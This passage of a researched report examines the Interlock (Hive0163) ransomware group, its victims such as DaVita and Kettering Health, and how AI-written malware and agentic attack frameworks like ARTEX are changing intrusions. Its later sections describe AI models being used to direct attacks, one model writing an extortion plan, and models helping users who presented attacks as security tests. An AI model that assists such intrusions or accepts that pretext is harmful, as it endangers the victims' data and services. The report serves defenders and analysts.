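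One rule allowed a file, found on the same server, that IBM identified as the Interlock ransomware disguised with JunkFiction. So the policy was fairly clearly meant to let the ransomware run and to block software that might stop it. Dropbox and Google Drive may have been included as other routes for stolen data, though IBM does not say so.

It is unclear whether the group ever used the policy successfully. Imposing it normally requires administrator rights, so it would be useful late in an intrusion, after the group had taken over an account with those rights. An unexpected change to these policies is therefore a serious warning sign. The group may have prepared the file for a particular Sophos customer, or it may have chosen Sophos only because it often encountered the company's products.

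### How the two collections compare

Neither company claims to list everything it found, so a tool in only one column below may also have been on the other company's server.

| Purpose | Amazon's server | IBM's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling infected machines | One backdoor in JavaScript and Java, and one for web servers | NodeSnake, InterlockRAT, Supper, Sliver |
| Spare remote access | ScreenConnect | ScreenConnect |
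| Exploring the network | Custom survey script | Port scanner, database finder |
| Examining memory | Volatility | Volatility |
| Finding certificate mistakes | Certify | Certify (identical file) |
| Relaying traffic | Script that sets up relay servers | SystemBC |
| Link to extortion | Ransom note | Three copies of the ransomware |

AWS and IBM X-Force give the same hash for Certify, so the two copies are identical. The match does not by itself show that the same group used both, even though the attackers altered most of their files for each target. Certify is a public tool and ready-made copies circulate online, so unrelated attackers could have downloaded the same one. The match would be stronger evidence if this copy were rare, but neither company says how common it is.

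Such matches can be weak evidence, as the port scanner on IBM's servers shows. Health-ISAC includes the identical file in its August 2026 list of files connected with Interlock and describes it as a malicious program posing as Internet Explorer. IBM identifies it as Advanced Port Scanner, a legitimate program. Everyone who downloads that version gets the same file, including IT staff with no connection to Interlock.

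The two collections may also overlap simply because one of IBM's two servers was the same machine as Amazon's. If so, the matching hash would only mean that both companies had found the same file. IBM's other server had a different address from Amazon's.

A match between custom tools would be much better evidence. The backdoors in the two collections appear to belong to the same family, judging by their functions and programming languages. Analysts would have to compare the code to confirm this, because hashes can't link files that the attackers changed for each target. For now, the main reason to connect the collections is that one contains Interlock's ransom note and the other contains its ransomware.

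### What the findings suggest about the group's skill

According to Amazon, Interlock exploited a previously unknown flaw in a major company's firewall software from late January to early March 2026. IBM X-Force dates the Slopoly intrusion to early 2026, so the group had a rare and valuable exploit at about the time it was using a mediocre script that an AI model had probably written.

Amazon's evidence shows only that the group had a working exploit, not that it found the flaw itself. Help Net Security writes that Interlock seems to have found the flaw before Cisco did, but the group could have bought the exploit, much as it reportedly gets access to networks from brokers. That would take money and contacts rather than the technical skill needed to find a zero-day. Amazon does not report any sign that AI helped to find the flaw or write the exploit.

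The group may also have divided the work, with different people trying out Slopoly and attacking Cisco's software. A single skilled team might also have done both, since a spare backdoor can be simple.

The group also seems to have used the exploit alongside its usual methods. Health-ISAC's August profile still describes fake updates and ClickFix as the ways the group gets in, and the servers IBM examined held exploits for years-old flaws. The group appears to use whatever works on a given target, so the quality of any one tool, including Slopoly, is a poor measure of what the group can do.

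## Who was attacked, according to leak sites and official records

IBM X-Force does not name the organisation where it found Slopoly. Its later study gives only totals, reporting that Interlock claimed around 80 victims on its leak site in 2025, most of them in the United States. Other sources name victims and attribute the attacks to Interlock. Those victims count as Hive0163's because IBM treats the two names as equivalent.

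None of those sources connects a named victim with Slopoly. Two of the best-documented attacks of 2026, on a Pennsylvania college and a Minnesota county, almost certainly came too late to be the one IBM investigated. The college announced its attack on 9 March, three days before IBM published its report, and the county was attacked in April.

### DaVita

DaVita is a US company that provides dialysis, which cleans the blood of people whose kidneys do not work properly. According to DaVita's *Notice of Data Breach*, an intruder had access to some of its servers, mainly at its laboratories, from 24 March 2025 until 12 April, when the company discovered and ended the intrusion. Those 19 days fit Forescout's estimate of how long the group usually stays inside a network.

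The attackers encrypted parts of DaVita's network, and the company switched to backup systems and manual procedures. Its dialysis centres stayed open. DaVita (2025) reported about 7.2 million US treatments for the second quarter, 0.4% more per day than in the first, so any effect on total treatments was small.

The larger harm was to privacy. The data, which varied by person, came from a laboratory database and included names, Social Security numbers, insurance details and test results. DaVita told the US health department that the breach affected 2,689,826 people, according to The HIPAA Journal's *DaVita Confirms 2.7 Million Individuals Affected by Ransomware Attack* (2025). Claims Journal (2025) reported a rounded total of 2.7 million from the department's website. DaVita was treating only about 283,100 patients in mid-2025, so the database presumably held many former patients' records.

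*DaVita Confirms Data Breach Impacting 2.4 Million Patients* (Constantinescu, 2025) reports that DaVita later lowered its official count of affected patients to nearly 2.4 million. The HIPAA Journal's *DaVita Agrees to Pay $15 Million to Settle Data Breach Litigation* reports that about 2.3 million people are eligible for the settlement, but its estimate of $4.17 each from a $10 million fund implies 2.4 million. Duplicate records would be an ordinary explanation for the reduction, though neither article gives a reason.

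State records were less reliable. In early August 2025, reports from five states totaled 1,030,495 people, of whom 915,952 came from Oregon's report. The Oregon figure may have included people from other states, since it is hard to believe that a dialysis company had data on more than a fifth of Oregon's population.

Interlock's claims are harder to check. The group said it had stolen more than 20 terabytes, including databases with over 200 million rows of patient data. It offered 1.5 terabytes for download and said it was selling the databases. The row count is consistent with the official number of people, since it averages about 74 rows each and dialysis patients have frequent blood tests. DaVita confirmed in its notice that an intruder removed data but did not say how much.

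The notice does not mention Interlock or ransomware either. The main public evidence of who attacked DaVita is Interlock's claim of responsibility and the files it posted. The HIPAA Journal had not checked whether those files contained patient data. One of the lawsuits alleges that Interlock published personal information after DaVita failed to pay, according to Healthcare Dive (2026).

DaVita spent about $13.5 million responding to the attack in the second quarter of 2025, mostly to restore systems and hire outside specialists. That excludes the cost of interrupted business. Healthcare Dive puts the cost for the whole year at $25 million. DaVita has also agreed to the $15 million settlement without admitting liability, and affected people who file claims can expect about $50 each. The size of Interlock's demand is not public, so it is unclear whether refusing to pay saved DaVita money.

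### Kettering Health

The attack on Kettering Health, which runs 14 medical centres in Ohio, interrupted care. The hospital group discovered it on 20 May 2025. According to The HIPAA Journal's *Kettering Health Ransomware Attack* (2026), the attackers had been inside its network since 9 April, about twice as long as at DaVita.

Kettering shut down around 600 applications. It cancelled scheduled procedures that day, and staff recorded patient information on paper. Emergency rooms stayed open, but for a time ambulances took patients elsewhere. The electronic records system came back on 2 June, and surgery, imaging and doctors' appointments returned to normal by 10 June.

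Some patients say the effects lasted much longer. A law firm has combined 44 lawsuits against Kettering into one complaint. Patients allege delayed treatment in 37 of them and denial of care in eight. Some say their appointments were postponed by months or never took place. The numbers come from the patients' lawyers, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

The evidence that Interlock was responsible is better for Kettering Health than for DaVita, because the victim named the group. Kettering Health (2025) wrote on 5 June that it had "reason to believe" Interlock had launched the attack, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) repeated the attribution after services resumed. CNN had also obtained a ransom note that pointed to Interlock.

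Kettering administrators said on 23 May that they had had no direct contact with the attackers and had not paid, according to the Journal-News. Interlock then posted what it described as 941 gigabytes of Kettering's data, in more than 730,000 files, on its leak site. The file names suggested that the data included payroll records, identity documents and patient files.

It took a long time to establish how many people this affected. In early June 2025, Kettering's chief executive spoke of "a small subset" of patients. In July, Kettering gave the health department a placeholder figure of 501, which was still on the department's website the following March. The total is now 1,695,382. Until the figure was updated, the federal list left out nearly all of the people affected by one of Interlock's largest breaches.

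### Local governments

Much of the public record on smaller victims comes from Comparitech, a consumer-technology website that tracks ransomware groups' claims and asks the victims about them. Comparitech (2025) reports that St. Paul, Minnesota, refused to pay Interlock after a breach in July 2025. It also attributes attacks on four other local governments to the group: Wayne County in Michigan, Noblesville in Indiana, Box Elder County in Utah, and West Lothian Council in Scotland. The known effects vary greatly. The West Lothian attack disrupted the schools' network for more than a week, while Noblesville notified only 1,841 people.

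Winona County, another Minnesota government, says it was attacked on 7 April 2026. Comparitech's *Cybercriminals say they hacked Winona County, MN (again)* (2026) reports that the county took systems offline and told its roughly 50,000 residents to expect delays. Interlock later posted sample images and claimed to have stolen more than two million files.

The county has not acknowledged Interlock's claim, but it did announce that the criminals responsible for the attack had released information from its network. This indirectly confirms that Interlock was behind the attack, unless a different group published the county's data at about the same time. The county's announcement doesn't confirm the number of files.

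This was the second ransomware attack on Winona County in four months. The first, in January, led the county to declare a state of emergency. Its preliminary investigation found that a different criminal was responsible for the January attack, so that attack should not count towards Interlock's total. The county said improvements it was making after the first attack helped it detect the second.

### Schools and colleges

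Community College of Beaver County, in Pennsylvania, announced on 9 March 2026 that hackers had encrypted some of its data and demanded payment. Students and staff lost access to grades, transcripts and financial information. The college closed its campus until the following Monday, and in-person classes did not fully resume until 30 March, according to Comparitech's *Cybercriminals say they hacked a Pennsylvania community college* (2026). More than 7,000 students enrol there each semester.

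Interlock claimed the attack and said it had taken 780 gigabytes. The college confirmed the encryption but had not said who was responsible or what information the attackers had taken.

Texas Tech University Health Sciences Center, which trains health professionals and treats patients, is a much larger education case. It has notified more than 1.6 million people. DaVita, Kettering and this centre together account for nearly six million people, although anyone with records at more than one of them would be counted more than once.

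In October 2025, Interlock claimed to have stolen 354 gigabytes from Kearney Public Schools in Nebraska. Comparitech's *Ransomware gang says it hacked Kearney Public Schools* quotes the superintendent, who believed the attack had compromised a camera server, the phone system and possibly some shared staff drives. He said Interlock could have been responsible, but he was not certain. The schools restored their systems within days.

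He also said nobody had asked the district for a ransom. Interlock could still have been responsible, because the group names its price only after a victim contacts it. A district that restored its systems and ignored the ransom note could accurately say it had never received a demand.

Other victims that Comparitech lists for 2026 include Wagon Mound Public Schools in New Mexico, the charity Goodwill Industries and the British firm Urban Edge Architecture. Sophos does not name the customer in the Interlock attack it investigated in March 2026.

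### Why the counts differ

Published counts of Interlock's victims range from 16 to 123. Most of the difference comes from the periods they cover and what they count.

| Source | Period | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-ISAC | Late 2024 to July 2025 | 51 | Attacks in all sectors |
| IBM X-Force | 2025 | About 80 | Victims claimed on the leak site |
| Comparitech | October 2024 to October 2025 | 66 | 32 confirmed attacks and 34 unconfirmed |
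| Comparitech | October 2024 to spring 2026 | 98 | 47 confirmed attacks and 51 unconfirmed |
| Comparitech | 2026, up to about June | 16 | Six confirmed attacks and ten unconfirmed |
| RansomLook | Up to 31 August 2026 | 123 | Posts on the leak site |

IBM's figure is roughly compatible with Comparitech's for late 2025, although it looks higher. In a slightly later 2025 article, Comparitech counted 72 claims, 58 from that year and the other 14 from 2024. By spring 2026 the total was 98, of which at most 16 could have been from 2026. Subtracting the 14 and the 16 leaves at least 68 for 2025, or closer to 80 if only a few of the 2026 claims had appeared by then.

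RansomLook has the highest figure partly because it covers the longest period. Its software collects posts automatically, so it could count a victim twice if Interlock posted about it twice. It could also miss victims, because the page carries the label "degraded parser", which suggests that the collection was not working fully.

Comparitech calls an attack confirmed when the targeted organisation has acknowledged it, even if the organisation has not agreed that Interlock was responsible. For example, Comparitech counts the Beaver County attack as confirmed, although the college had not acknowledged Interlock's claim.

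About half of the group's claims meet this standard, and the proportion has hardly changed. It was 13 of 26 in April 2025, 16 of 33 in May and 47 of 98 a year later. This suggests that nearly half of the listed organisations were attacked. Others may have been too, because a private company may have no duty to disclose an attack and good reasons not to.

The proportion for 2026 alone is lower, at six of 16, probably because confirmation takes time. According to Comparitech, educational institutions take an average of 4.8 months to notify the people affected by a breach.

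### Whom the leak site misses

Interlock uses its leak site to pressure victims, so the site is a biased record of its attacks. Sophos writes that the group names victims who decline to pay. An organisation that pays quickly may never appear, and neither will one that stops the attackers before they steal anything.

The number of victims missing from the leak site depends on how many paid before the group named them, which is unknown for Interlock. If, hypothetically, a quarter of victims had paid by then, 80 claims would correspond to about 107 attacks, and if half had, to 160. Even an accurate count of the posts could therefore be far below the number of attacks.

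The bias also affects which kinds of victims appear on the leak site. A city council that has to justify its spending in public may be more likely to refuse to pay a ransom than a private company that can pay quietly. If so, public bodies would be overrepresented on the site even if Interlock attacked them only as often as companies. Comparitech's confirmed cases would exaggerate this further, because a school that closes for a week has to explain the closure publicly.

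The group also has a motive to exaggerate how much it has stolen, since a larger theft makes its threat more frightening. Volume is a poor measure of harm because video takes up far more space than text. Interlock claimed 208 gigabytes from the police department in Shelbyville, Kentucky, including camera recordings. A few hours of video can fill as much storage as the medical records of many thousands of people.

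Outsiders have limited opportunities to check the leaked files. RansomLook lists 180 addresses from which the group has distributed files, but average availability across all of the group's addresses was only 11% in August 2026, so most of the files were probably offline at any given time. Victims may still be exposed, because anyone who downloaded the data earlier may still have it.

### Sectors and countries

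Health-ISAC reports in its August 2026 profile that the group has claimed more attacks on education than on health, though health is among its four most frequent sectors. By July 2025, seven of the 51 attacks known to Health-ISAC, or 14%, had hit health organisations. By spring 2026, 15 of the 47 confirmed attacks in Comparitech's figures, or 32%, were on schools, universities and similar institutions. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because Comparitech's excludes unconfirmed attacks.

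The profile also lists manufacturing, law, government and construction. It calls all of these "prioritized sectors", but it also describes the group as opportunistic, choosing targets for their weaknesses and the access available. The list therefore seems to record whom the group has hit and may not reflect a plan. Cisco Talos had also concluded from the variety of victims in 2024 that the group was opportunistic.

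The group's methods suggest that it doesn't target hospitals in particular. Its fake updates imitate Chrome, Teams and remote-connection software, which are used in almost any office. It also hacks websites to reach their visitors, and it has little control over where those visitors work. Lures that imitated medical software would work better against hospitals, but none of the group's known lures do this.

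Interlock can still be selective after it gets in. An attacker with access to several networks will probably spend more time on an organisation that has sensitive records and cannot tolerate a long shutdown. Hospitals and schools would then be attacked more often even if Interlock never set out to find them. But schools might also be common victims because their security budgets are small, or because they refuse to pay and so end up on the leak site. Current figures are not enough to distinguish these explanations. To show deliberate targeting, researchers would at least need to compare Interlock's mix of victims with those of other ransomware groups that get in the same way.

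Known victims outside the United States include West Lothian Council and Urban Edge Architecture in Britain, and Loyola College in Australia. BlackFog (2025), a security company, reports that Loyola confirmed an incident after Interlock listed it, and that the group published 591 gigabytes of data. Comparitech mentions a "Loyola University" that confirmed a breach from August 2025, which is probably the same school under the wrong name. Because several US universities are called Loyola, an error like this could easily lead to an Australian victim being counted as American.

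Named cases probably overstate the American share of victims somewhat, because US states require organisations to notify people of data breaches and most of the trackers used here work in English. But IBM's finding of a US majority comes from the leak site itself, which is less affected by these biases.

### Arrests, charges and sanctions

No public arrest, criminal charge or sanction appears to have named Interlock, but authorities have acted against businesses that serve ransomware groups in general. In July 2026, the US Treasury sanctioned a man who sold crypters, as well as First VPN Service and its administrator. The service helped criminals hide where they were connecting from. Britain coordinated with the US on the action, and European police had taken down the service's servers in May, according to SC Media's *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs*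 (2026).

It is unclear whether Interlock used either supplier. Losing a crypter seller might not affect the group much, because it mostly relies on JunkFiction, which seems to be private. Losing a hosting company would probably matter more, since the group needs servers for its backdoors and stolen files.

US prosecutors have also charged three Russians and two companies over "bulletproof" hosting, which means renting servers to criminals and ignoring complaints about them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes* puts the victims' losses at more than $62 million. The indictment dates from December 2024, when Interlock was about three months old, so it can have little to do with Interlock's attacks.

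That indictment remained secret until July 2026, about 19 months after the grand jury returned it. Prosecutors could be holding similar charges against members of Interlock, so the lack of public charges is weak evidence that investigators have not identified anyone. The group was still active at the end of August 2026, when RansomLook counted four new posts in 30 days.

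## Whether AI-written malware is changing ransomware

By December 2026, investigators had good evidence that AI was helping some criminals attack more organisations, and do so faster. There is less evidence that AI had changed ransomware in particular, and for Hive0163 the only evidence is one backdoor, Slopoly. IBM X-Force still sees Slopoly as an early sign of a much larger change. It made its forecasts in March and June 2026, so later cases offer a partial test of them.

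### What IBM expects

IBM X-Force argues that AI has cut the cost of writing software, including malware, so criminals can produce more of it in less time. It calls this "a numbers game" and expects little improvement in sophistication at first. It also warns defenders not to dismiss mediocre tools, since attackers often don't need good ones.

IBM also expects more "ephemeral" malware, which criminals generate for one attack and then discard. Investigators often use malware to judge who carried out an attack and how capable they are. Both are harder to judge if a gang can replace its backdoor each time, because the new program hasn't appeared in earlier attacks and took too little effort to reveal much about its author.

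In its June study, IBM X-Force added that cheap development could make access brokers and ransomware operators less distinct. Criminals specialise partly because few can do all the work of breaking in, writing malware, taking over a network and negotiating. A broker who can get the missing tools from an AI model may decide to keep access to a victim's network and collect the whole ransom.

IBM expects a second stage in which AI makes decisions during attacks. In March, it knew of only isolated cases, which it attributed to well-resourced groups or to experiments.

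### Three uses of AI in an attack

A criminal can use an AI model to write malware before an attack begins, as Hive0163 probably did with Slopoly. The finished script runs without the model, so the AI company could not stop it by later closing the criminal's account.

Other malware uses an AI model while running on the victim's computer. Google describes an experimental program, PROMPTFLUX, that has Google's Gemini model rewrite its code and then saves the new version. This makes PROMPTFLUX polymorphic, whereas Slopoly is only described that way in its code comments. PROMPTFLUX can't rewrite itself if Google blocks its access to Gemini, and network monitoring may reveal an unfamiliar program contacting an AI service.

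AI can also direct an attack. The operator sets a goal, such as finding customer records, and a program called an agentic framework sends that goal to an AI model. The model proposes a step, the framework carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) summarises Microsoft's analysis of an intruder who used a framework called CyberStrikeAI to attack an internet provider.

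The intruder was searching subscriber records within seven minutes of the first command Microsoft recovered, and had placed remote-access tools on three more servers within 13 minutes. When direct outside connections failed, the framework set up a relay through another server in the network. Defenders contained the attack within a few hours. A person may have guided the attack, but the framework handled the individual steps much faster than someone typing commands could have.

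These uses differ in how much time they can save. In a hypothetical attack that takes 100 hours, ten of them spent writing malware, a model that makes the writing ten times faster cuts the total to 91 hours. A framework that makes 80 of those hours' work ten times faster cuts the total to 28. Evidence about frameworks is therefore a poor guide to what a gang gains from a script like Slopoly.

### Faster attacks

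Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026*, published in February 2026, has the broadest figures on attack speed. It draws on more than 750 cases that the company's Unit 42 team handled. In the fastest quarter of intrusions, attackers reached data theft in 1.2 hours, down from 4.8 hours a year earlier.

Unit 42 links this change to AI, but its figures do not separate AI from other causes. Weaknesses in logins and permissions played a material role in almost 90% of its investigations, and an intruder with a stolen administrator password may be able to start copying files immediately. The comparison also covers only the fastest quarter of intrusions, so the typical intrusion may have sped up much less. Unit 42 had previously simulated an AI-assisted attack that reached data theft in 25 minutes, which shows that this speed is possible but not how often criminals achieve it.

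One of Unit 42's ransomware cases resembles IBM's. Investigators recovered scripts that spread through the network, interfered with security software and installed the attackers' programs on hundreds of machines. The scripts had unusually thorough comments, several variants based on one template, and fallback methods in case a step failed. Unit 42 says only that these features are consistent with AI assistance, and IBM has the same kind of evidence for Slopoly. But the scripts carried out much more of the attack than Slopoly is known to have.

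The Unit 42 case also seems older than IBM's. Unit 42's cases run from October 2024 to September 2025, according to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), and IBM found Slopoly in early 2026. Slopoly was therefore probably not the first AI-written code used in a ransomware attack.

Unit 42's negotiators noticed possible AI use in an extortion case too. The criminals' replies were unusually consistent in tone, grammar and response time, though a human negotiator working from prepared answers could produce a similar pattern. A gang that automates its messages can negotiate with more victims at once.

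Unit 42 describes attackers as "still early" in adopting AI, but also writes that in 2025 they moved from experiments to "routine operational use". These descriptions are not entirely consistent, though both could be true if many attackers use AI for small tasks and few depend on it. Unit 42 acknowledges that much of the activity takes place on the attackers' own computers, where investigators cannot see it. Investigators have found only modest evidence on victims' machines. For example, few of the AI-linked samples that McBroom examined had turned up on computers running Palo Alto Networks' security software.

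### More attacks by less skilled people

A case from early 2026 fits IBM's "numbers game". AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group seeking money, who got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. From 11 January to 18 February, the attacker got into an average of about 15 firewalls a day.

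The attacker got into the firewalls without exploiting a flaw in them, because their owners had left the administration pages open to the internet with weak passwords and no two-factor authentication. AI helped the attacker write tools to find large numbers of such firewalls, sort through the settings stolen from them, and use the passwords in those settings to enter the organisations' networks.

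The evidence of AI use is much stronger here than for Slopoly. The attacker left AI-generated attack plans, source code and victims' data on a publicly accessible server, where Amazon's analysts found them. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services, and once gave one of them the complete layout of a victim's internal network, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach more machines.

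Amazon rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The attacker stole the full password databases of several organisations and targeted their backup servers. Ransomware gangs often target backups before encrypting files so that victims cannot restore them, but Amazon does not report any ransomware in this campaign. The attacker could not repair exploits that failed and mostly gave up on organisations that had installed their updates. But AI let the attacker try many more targets and find enough poorly protected ones to break into.

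The 600 firewalls belonged to fewer than 600 victims, since some organisations owned several. The case still gives some support to IBM's forecast about access brokers, because a single attacker did the broker's job of getting in and then began the work usually done by a ransomware operator.

Unit 42 saw a cruder use of AI at the extortion stage of an attack. A criminal who had stolen sensitive data but had no plan for using it asked an LLM for an extortion strategy and received one with deadlines and pressure tactics. The criminal then recorded a threatening video in bed, visibly drunk, reading the script from a screen. The LLM provided expertise that would normally come from an experienced extortionist, though Unit 42 does not say whether the victim paid.

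These cases show that AI can help a criminal take on unfamiliar parts of an attack, but not that brokers are losing customers, which would be better evidence that the division of labour is breaking down. The benefit may also depend on skill, since the skilled criminals in Biasini's study got more out of AI than the novices did. Established gangs could therefore gain as much as beginners.

### Attacks that AI directs

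IBM's second stage arrived within months. In July 2026, a developer released ARTEX, a free framework that uses AI agents to test an organisation's security, and criminals were using it by August. The developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), dated 13 November, ARTEX has continued to spread through copies, modified versions and a commercial edition.

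ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so users connect it to one, most often a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The FBI observed no guardrails in these models when users presented the task as a security test. In some intrusions, attackers using ARTEX gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting a system.

The FBI highlights two campaigns. In one, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In the other, attackers compromised ConnectWise's cloud backup service and gained access to more than 2,250 customer accounts. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* that Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to Chinese state-backed hackers. As the FBI describes them, neither campaign is a ransomware case.

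The number of ARTEX installations is less informative than it looks. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026), published on 5 November, counted 2,557 systems that had hosted it, of which 1,608 were live and publicly reachable. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) gives a December count of 8,427 internet addresses, 90% of which were first seen after the developer withdrew the tool.

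Some of these installations presumably belong to legitimate testers, researchers or curious people. A single operator may also account for several addresses, and researchers may have searched harder once ARTEX became notorious. But such counts miss installations behind firewalls. The figures are good evidence that withdrawing the tool did not stop its spread, but they are a poor guide to the number of attacks.

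On 16 November, Google described what it considers the first fully automated cyberattack. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the hackers used an AI system called exploit_agent. Whether it was the first depends on how "fully automated" is defined, since Check Point had already found ARTEX users who set a goal and left the agents to pursue it with very little human involvement. Google and the FBI agree that such tools are fast but conspicuous. They generate heavy traffic and leave many traces, which may trigger alarms, though perhaps too late for defenders to respond.

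The FBI returned to the subject on 5 December in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" where most sources would write "AI" and describes ARTEX as one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks. IBM was right about the direction of change, but its two stages overlapped more than the word "stage" implies, because the firewall attacker was already using AI to plan attacks in January, around the time Hive0163 was trying out Slopoly.

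### Why leading ransomware gangs may hold back

BushidoToken, a blogger who tracks ransomware campaigns daily, makes the best-argued case against applying all this to ransomware. In *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools* (22 November 2026), he writes that smaller and newer crews are experimenting with attack frameworks while leading affiliates, such as those of Akira, Qilin and Rhysida, are "conspicuously absent". He does not discuss Interlock.

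He argues that leading affiliates have little to gain. They attack large companies whose security teams watch the network day and night, so a noisy, unpredictable agent could lose them a ransom worth millions. They also already have methods that work. Current frameworks are best at finding a way in from the internet, but these affiliates usually buy that access from brokers. Their own work begins inside the network, where they take over Windows accounts and encrypt virtual machines, and he thinks the frameworks help little there.

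Some of the evidence supports him. Google found that attackers targeted the systems that run virtual machines in about 43% of the ransomware intrusions it handled in 2025, up from 29% in 2024. The FBI also records ARTEX attacks in which security software blocked attempts to reach the servers that control a Windows network. But the attack on the internet provider shows that a framework can already move quickly between Linux servers once it is inside.

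BushidoToken also points to security and cost. A commercial AI company may log a gang's commands, close its account or give its records to the police. Running a capable model privately requires expensive hardware, which export controls make harder to obtain in Russia. The security risk seems a good reason for caution, but cost seems less convincing given his own examples. One affiliate of the INC and Lynx ransomware operations spent about $4,500 on AI services, and an affiliate of INC and TheGentlemen spent about $23,900. Even the larger sum is under 2.5% of a $1 million ransom. Some criminals also avoid the bill. According to Greig, Amazon found ARTEX users who stole access keys for AI services and used them to pay for further thefts.

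These two affiliates are also exceptions to his argument, as he acknowledges. INC/Lynx and TheGentlemen are established operations that have each listed more than 1,000 victims. The first affiliate used CyberStrikeAI to attack FortiGate firewalls and then reportedly used it against Windows accounts and virtual machines, where BushidoToken considers frameworks weak. The second used a framework called Phantom, whose tools covered everything from surveying a target to setting the ransom. Phantom is a better example of IBM's blurred line than the firewall campaign, because one operator could use it for both the break-in and the extortion.

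Other leading gangs may be absent partly because of timing. ARTEX had been available for only about four months when BushidoToken wrote, and incident-response reports often appear months after the attacks. Unit 42's most recent cases were more than four months old when it published them. If leading affiliates began using ARTEX in September, public evidence might not appear until 2027.

BushidoToken thinks these gangs probably use private AI models to write scripts, disguise code, draft phishing messages and sort through stolen documents. Such help leaves few traces unless somebody makes a mistake, as happened with Slopoly. IBM could spot AI's probable role in that malware because nobody had removed telltale features such as extensive comments and an unused function.

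His reasons only partly apply to Hive0163. The group encrypts virtual machines and attacks organisations large enough to have security teams, so a noisy agent would be a risk for it too. But it reportedly finds some of its own ways into networks, through hacked websites and, in 2026, a flaw in Cisco's firewall software, so it has more use for a tool that searches for openings. It has also been careless at least once, leaving its toolkit exposed on a server, so it may worry less about what an AI company records.

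### What AI added for Hive0163

Hive0163 had no obvious need for Slopoly, which is written in PowerShell. According to IBM X-Force, the group already had a backdoor framework before the attack, with versions in PowerShell, PHP, C/C++, Java and JavaScript. By March 2026 the group was also altering most files for each target, and Amazon's account of that practice does not suggest that the group needed AI to do it.

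AI may have saved a programmer hours or days. That would hardly have shortened the attack, because the group usually spends weeks in a network. The programmer could have used the time to improve another tool, but an outside investigator could not see this benefit.

The script may have been more useful for its unfamiliarity. Security companies had been studying NodeSnake and InterlockRAT for more than a year, and a search for either could miss a program that shared no code with them. If investigators found the script and learned to recognise it, the gang could generate another in an afternoon instead of spending months developing a new backdoor. These advantages fit IBM's idea of ephemeral malware, but they depend on the group replacing its scripts regularly, and there is only one known example.

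The claims on Hive0163's leak site do not support the idea that AI has made the group more productive. Their pace seems to have fallen. Comparitech counted 16 for 2026 by about June, whereas IBM's figure of around 80 for 2025 averages about 40 per half-year. The two counts use different methods, however, and the site is an incomplete record of the group's attacks. A trial of one script would probably not change the total much anyway.

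There is also no evidence that the group used AI later. IBM X-Force names no other AI-written tool in its June study. Slopoly is missing from the study's summary of the group's main malware and from its list of tools from the two staging servers, though IBM says that list is incomplete. The group may have dropped Slopoly, kept it for attacks that IBM did not see, or moved on to other disposable scripts. BushidoToken does not connect Interlock with any attack framework, and the FBI describes ARTEX's users only in general terms.

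ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, as saying that all threat actors can be assumed to use AI "in some capacity", so he would probably expect Hive0163 to be using more of it than anyone has seen. The assumption is reasonable for a team that develops its own software, since legitimate programmers now use AI routinely. It does not help establish what the group uses AI for, or whether its attacks would be less successful without it.

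### Disposable malware and attribution

IBM easily connected Slopoly with Hive0163 because the attackers had installed it through InterlockRAT and the Interlock ransomware was in the same network. If IBM had found only the script on a server, it would have had much less evidence for the connection.

AI could weaken code comparison more than the group's existing alterations do. When the group alters a file for a new target, an analyst can still recognise its structure, including leftovers such as the command numbers that link Supper to InterlockRAT. A model can write a new program that does the same job without any of these leftovers. It can also create false links, because two unrelated criminals who ask the same model for a simple backdoor may get similar code. IBM X-Force expects many such lookalikes, which will be hard to attribute to a single developer.

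Investigators would still have other evidence, because new code does not change who controls a leak site, which servers the attackers rent or how they like to move stolen data. Preparing an attack with AI can also create new records, as the firewall attacker's plans did. The FBI notes that ARTEX sometimes leaves its name in network traffic and file names. The name identifies the tool, not the person using it, so it helps most when combined with servers or habits that investigators already know.

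### Detecting what attackers do

IBM's main advice on detection is to prioritise suspicious behaviour over known malware. Traditional security software compares files with a list of malicious ones or searches them for recognisable pieces of code. Someone has to find and analyse a malicious program before it can go on the list, and a script written for a single attack may never be used again. Behaviour-based software watches what programs and users do, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

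Slopoly's code was new, but it still had to contact a server, run commands and restart with the computer. To restart, it used a scheduled task named to look like part of Windows. AWS lists tasks with such misleading names among the warning signs in the firewall campaign, which had no known connection to Hive0163. A rule to detect these tasks could have caught both attackers, even if no one had seen Slopoly before.

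To detect AI-directed attacks, the FBI tells defenders to look for very fast decisions, failed requests that the attacker quickly modifies and repeats, and passwords used soon after the attacker discovers them. These signs should remain useful when criminals switch frameworks, though an operator could slow an agent down to make it less conspicuous.

Watching behaviour produces more false alarms than checking files against a list of known malicious ones. In an organisation with 5,000 computers, a rule that wrongly flags one computer in 1,000 each day would produce about five false alerts a day, and most organisations need many rules. Lists of known files are still worth keeping because they are accurate and take few resources to check, and because attackers reuse public tools. IBM also recommends searching for the files and addresses it has linked to Hive0163.

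Defenders also have to act quickly on what they detect. Hive0163 tends to stay for weeks, which gives them time to investigate an alert, but the intruder at the internet provider was reading subscriber records after seven minutes. Few security teams can assess a warning and disconnect a server that fast. Palo Alto Networks therefore advises organisations to automate part of the response, so that software can isolate a suspicious machine before an analyst looks at it.
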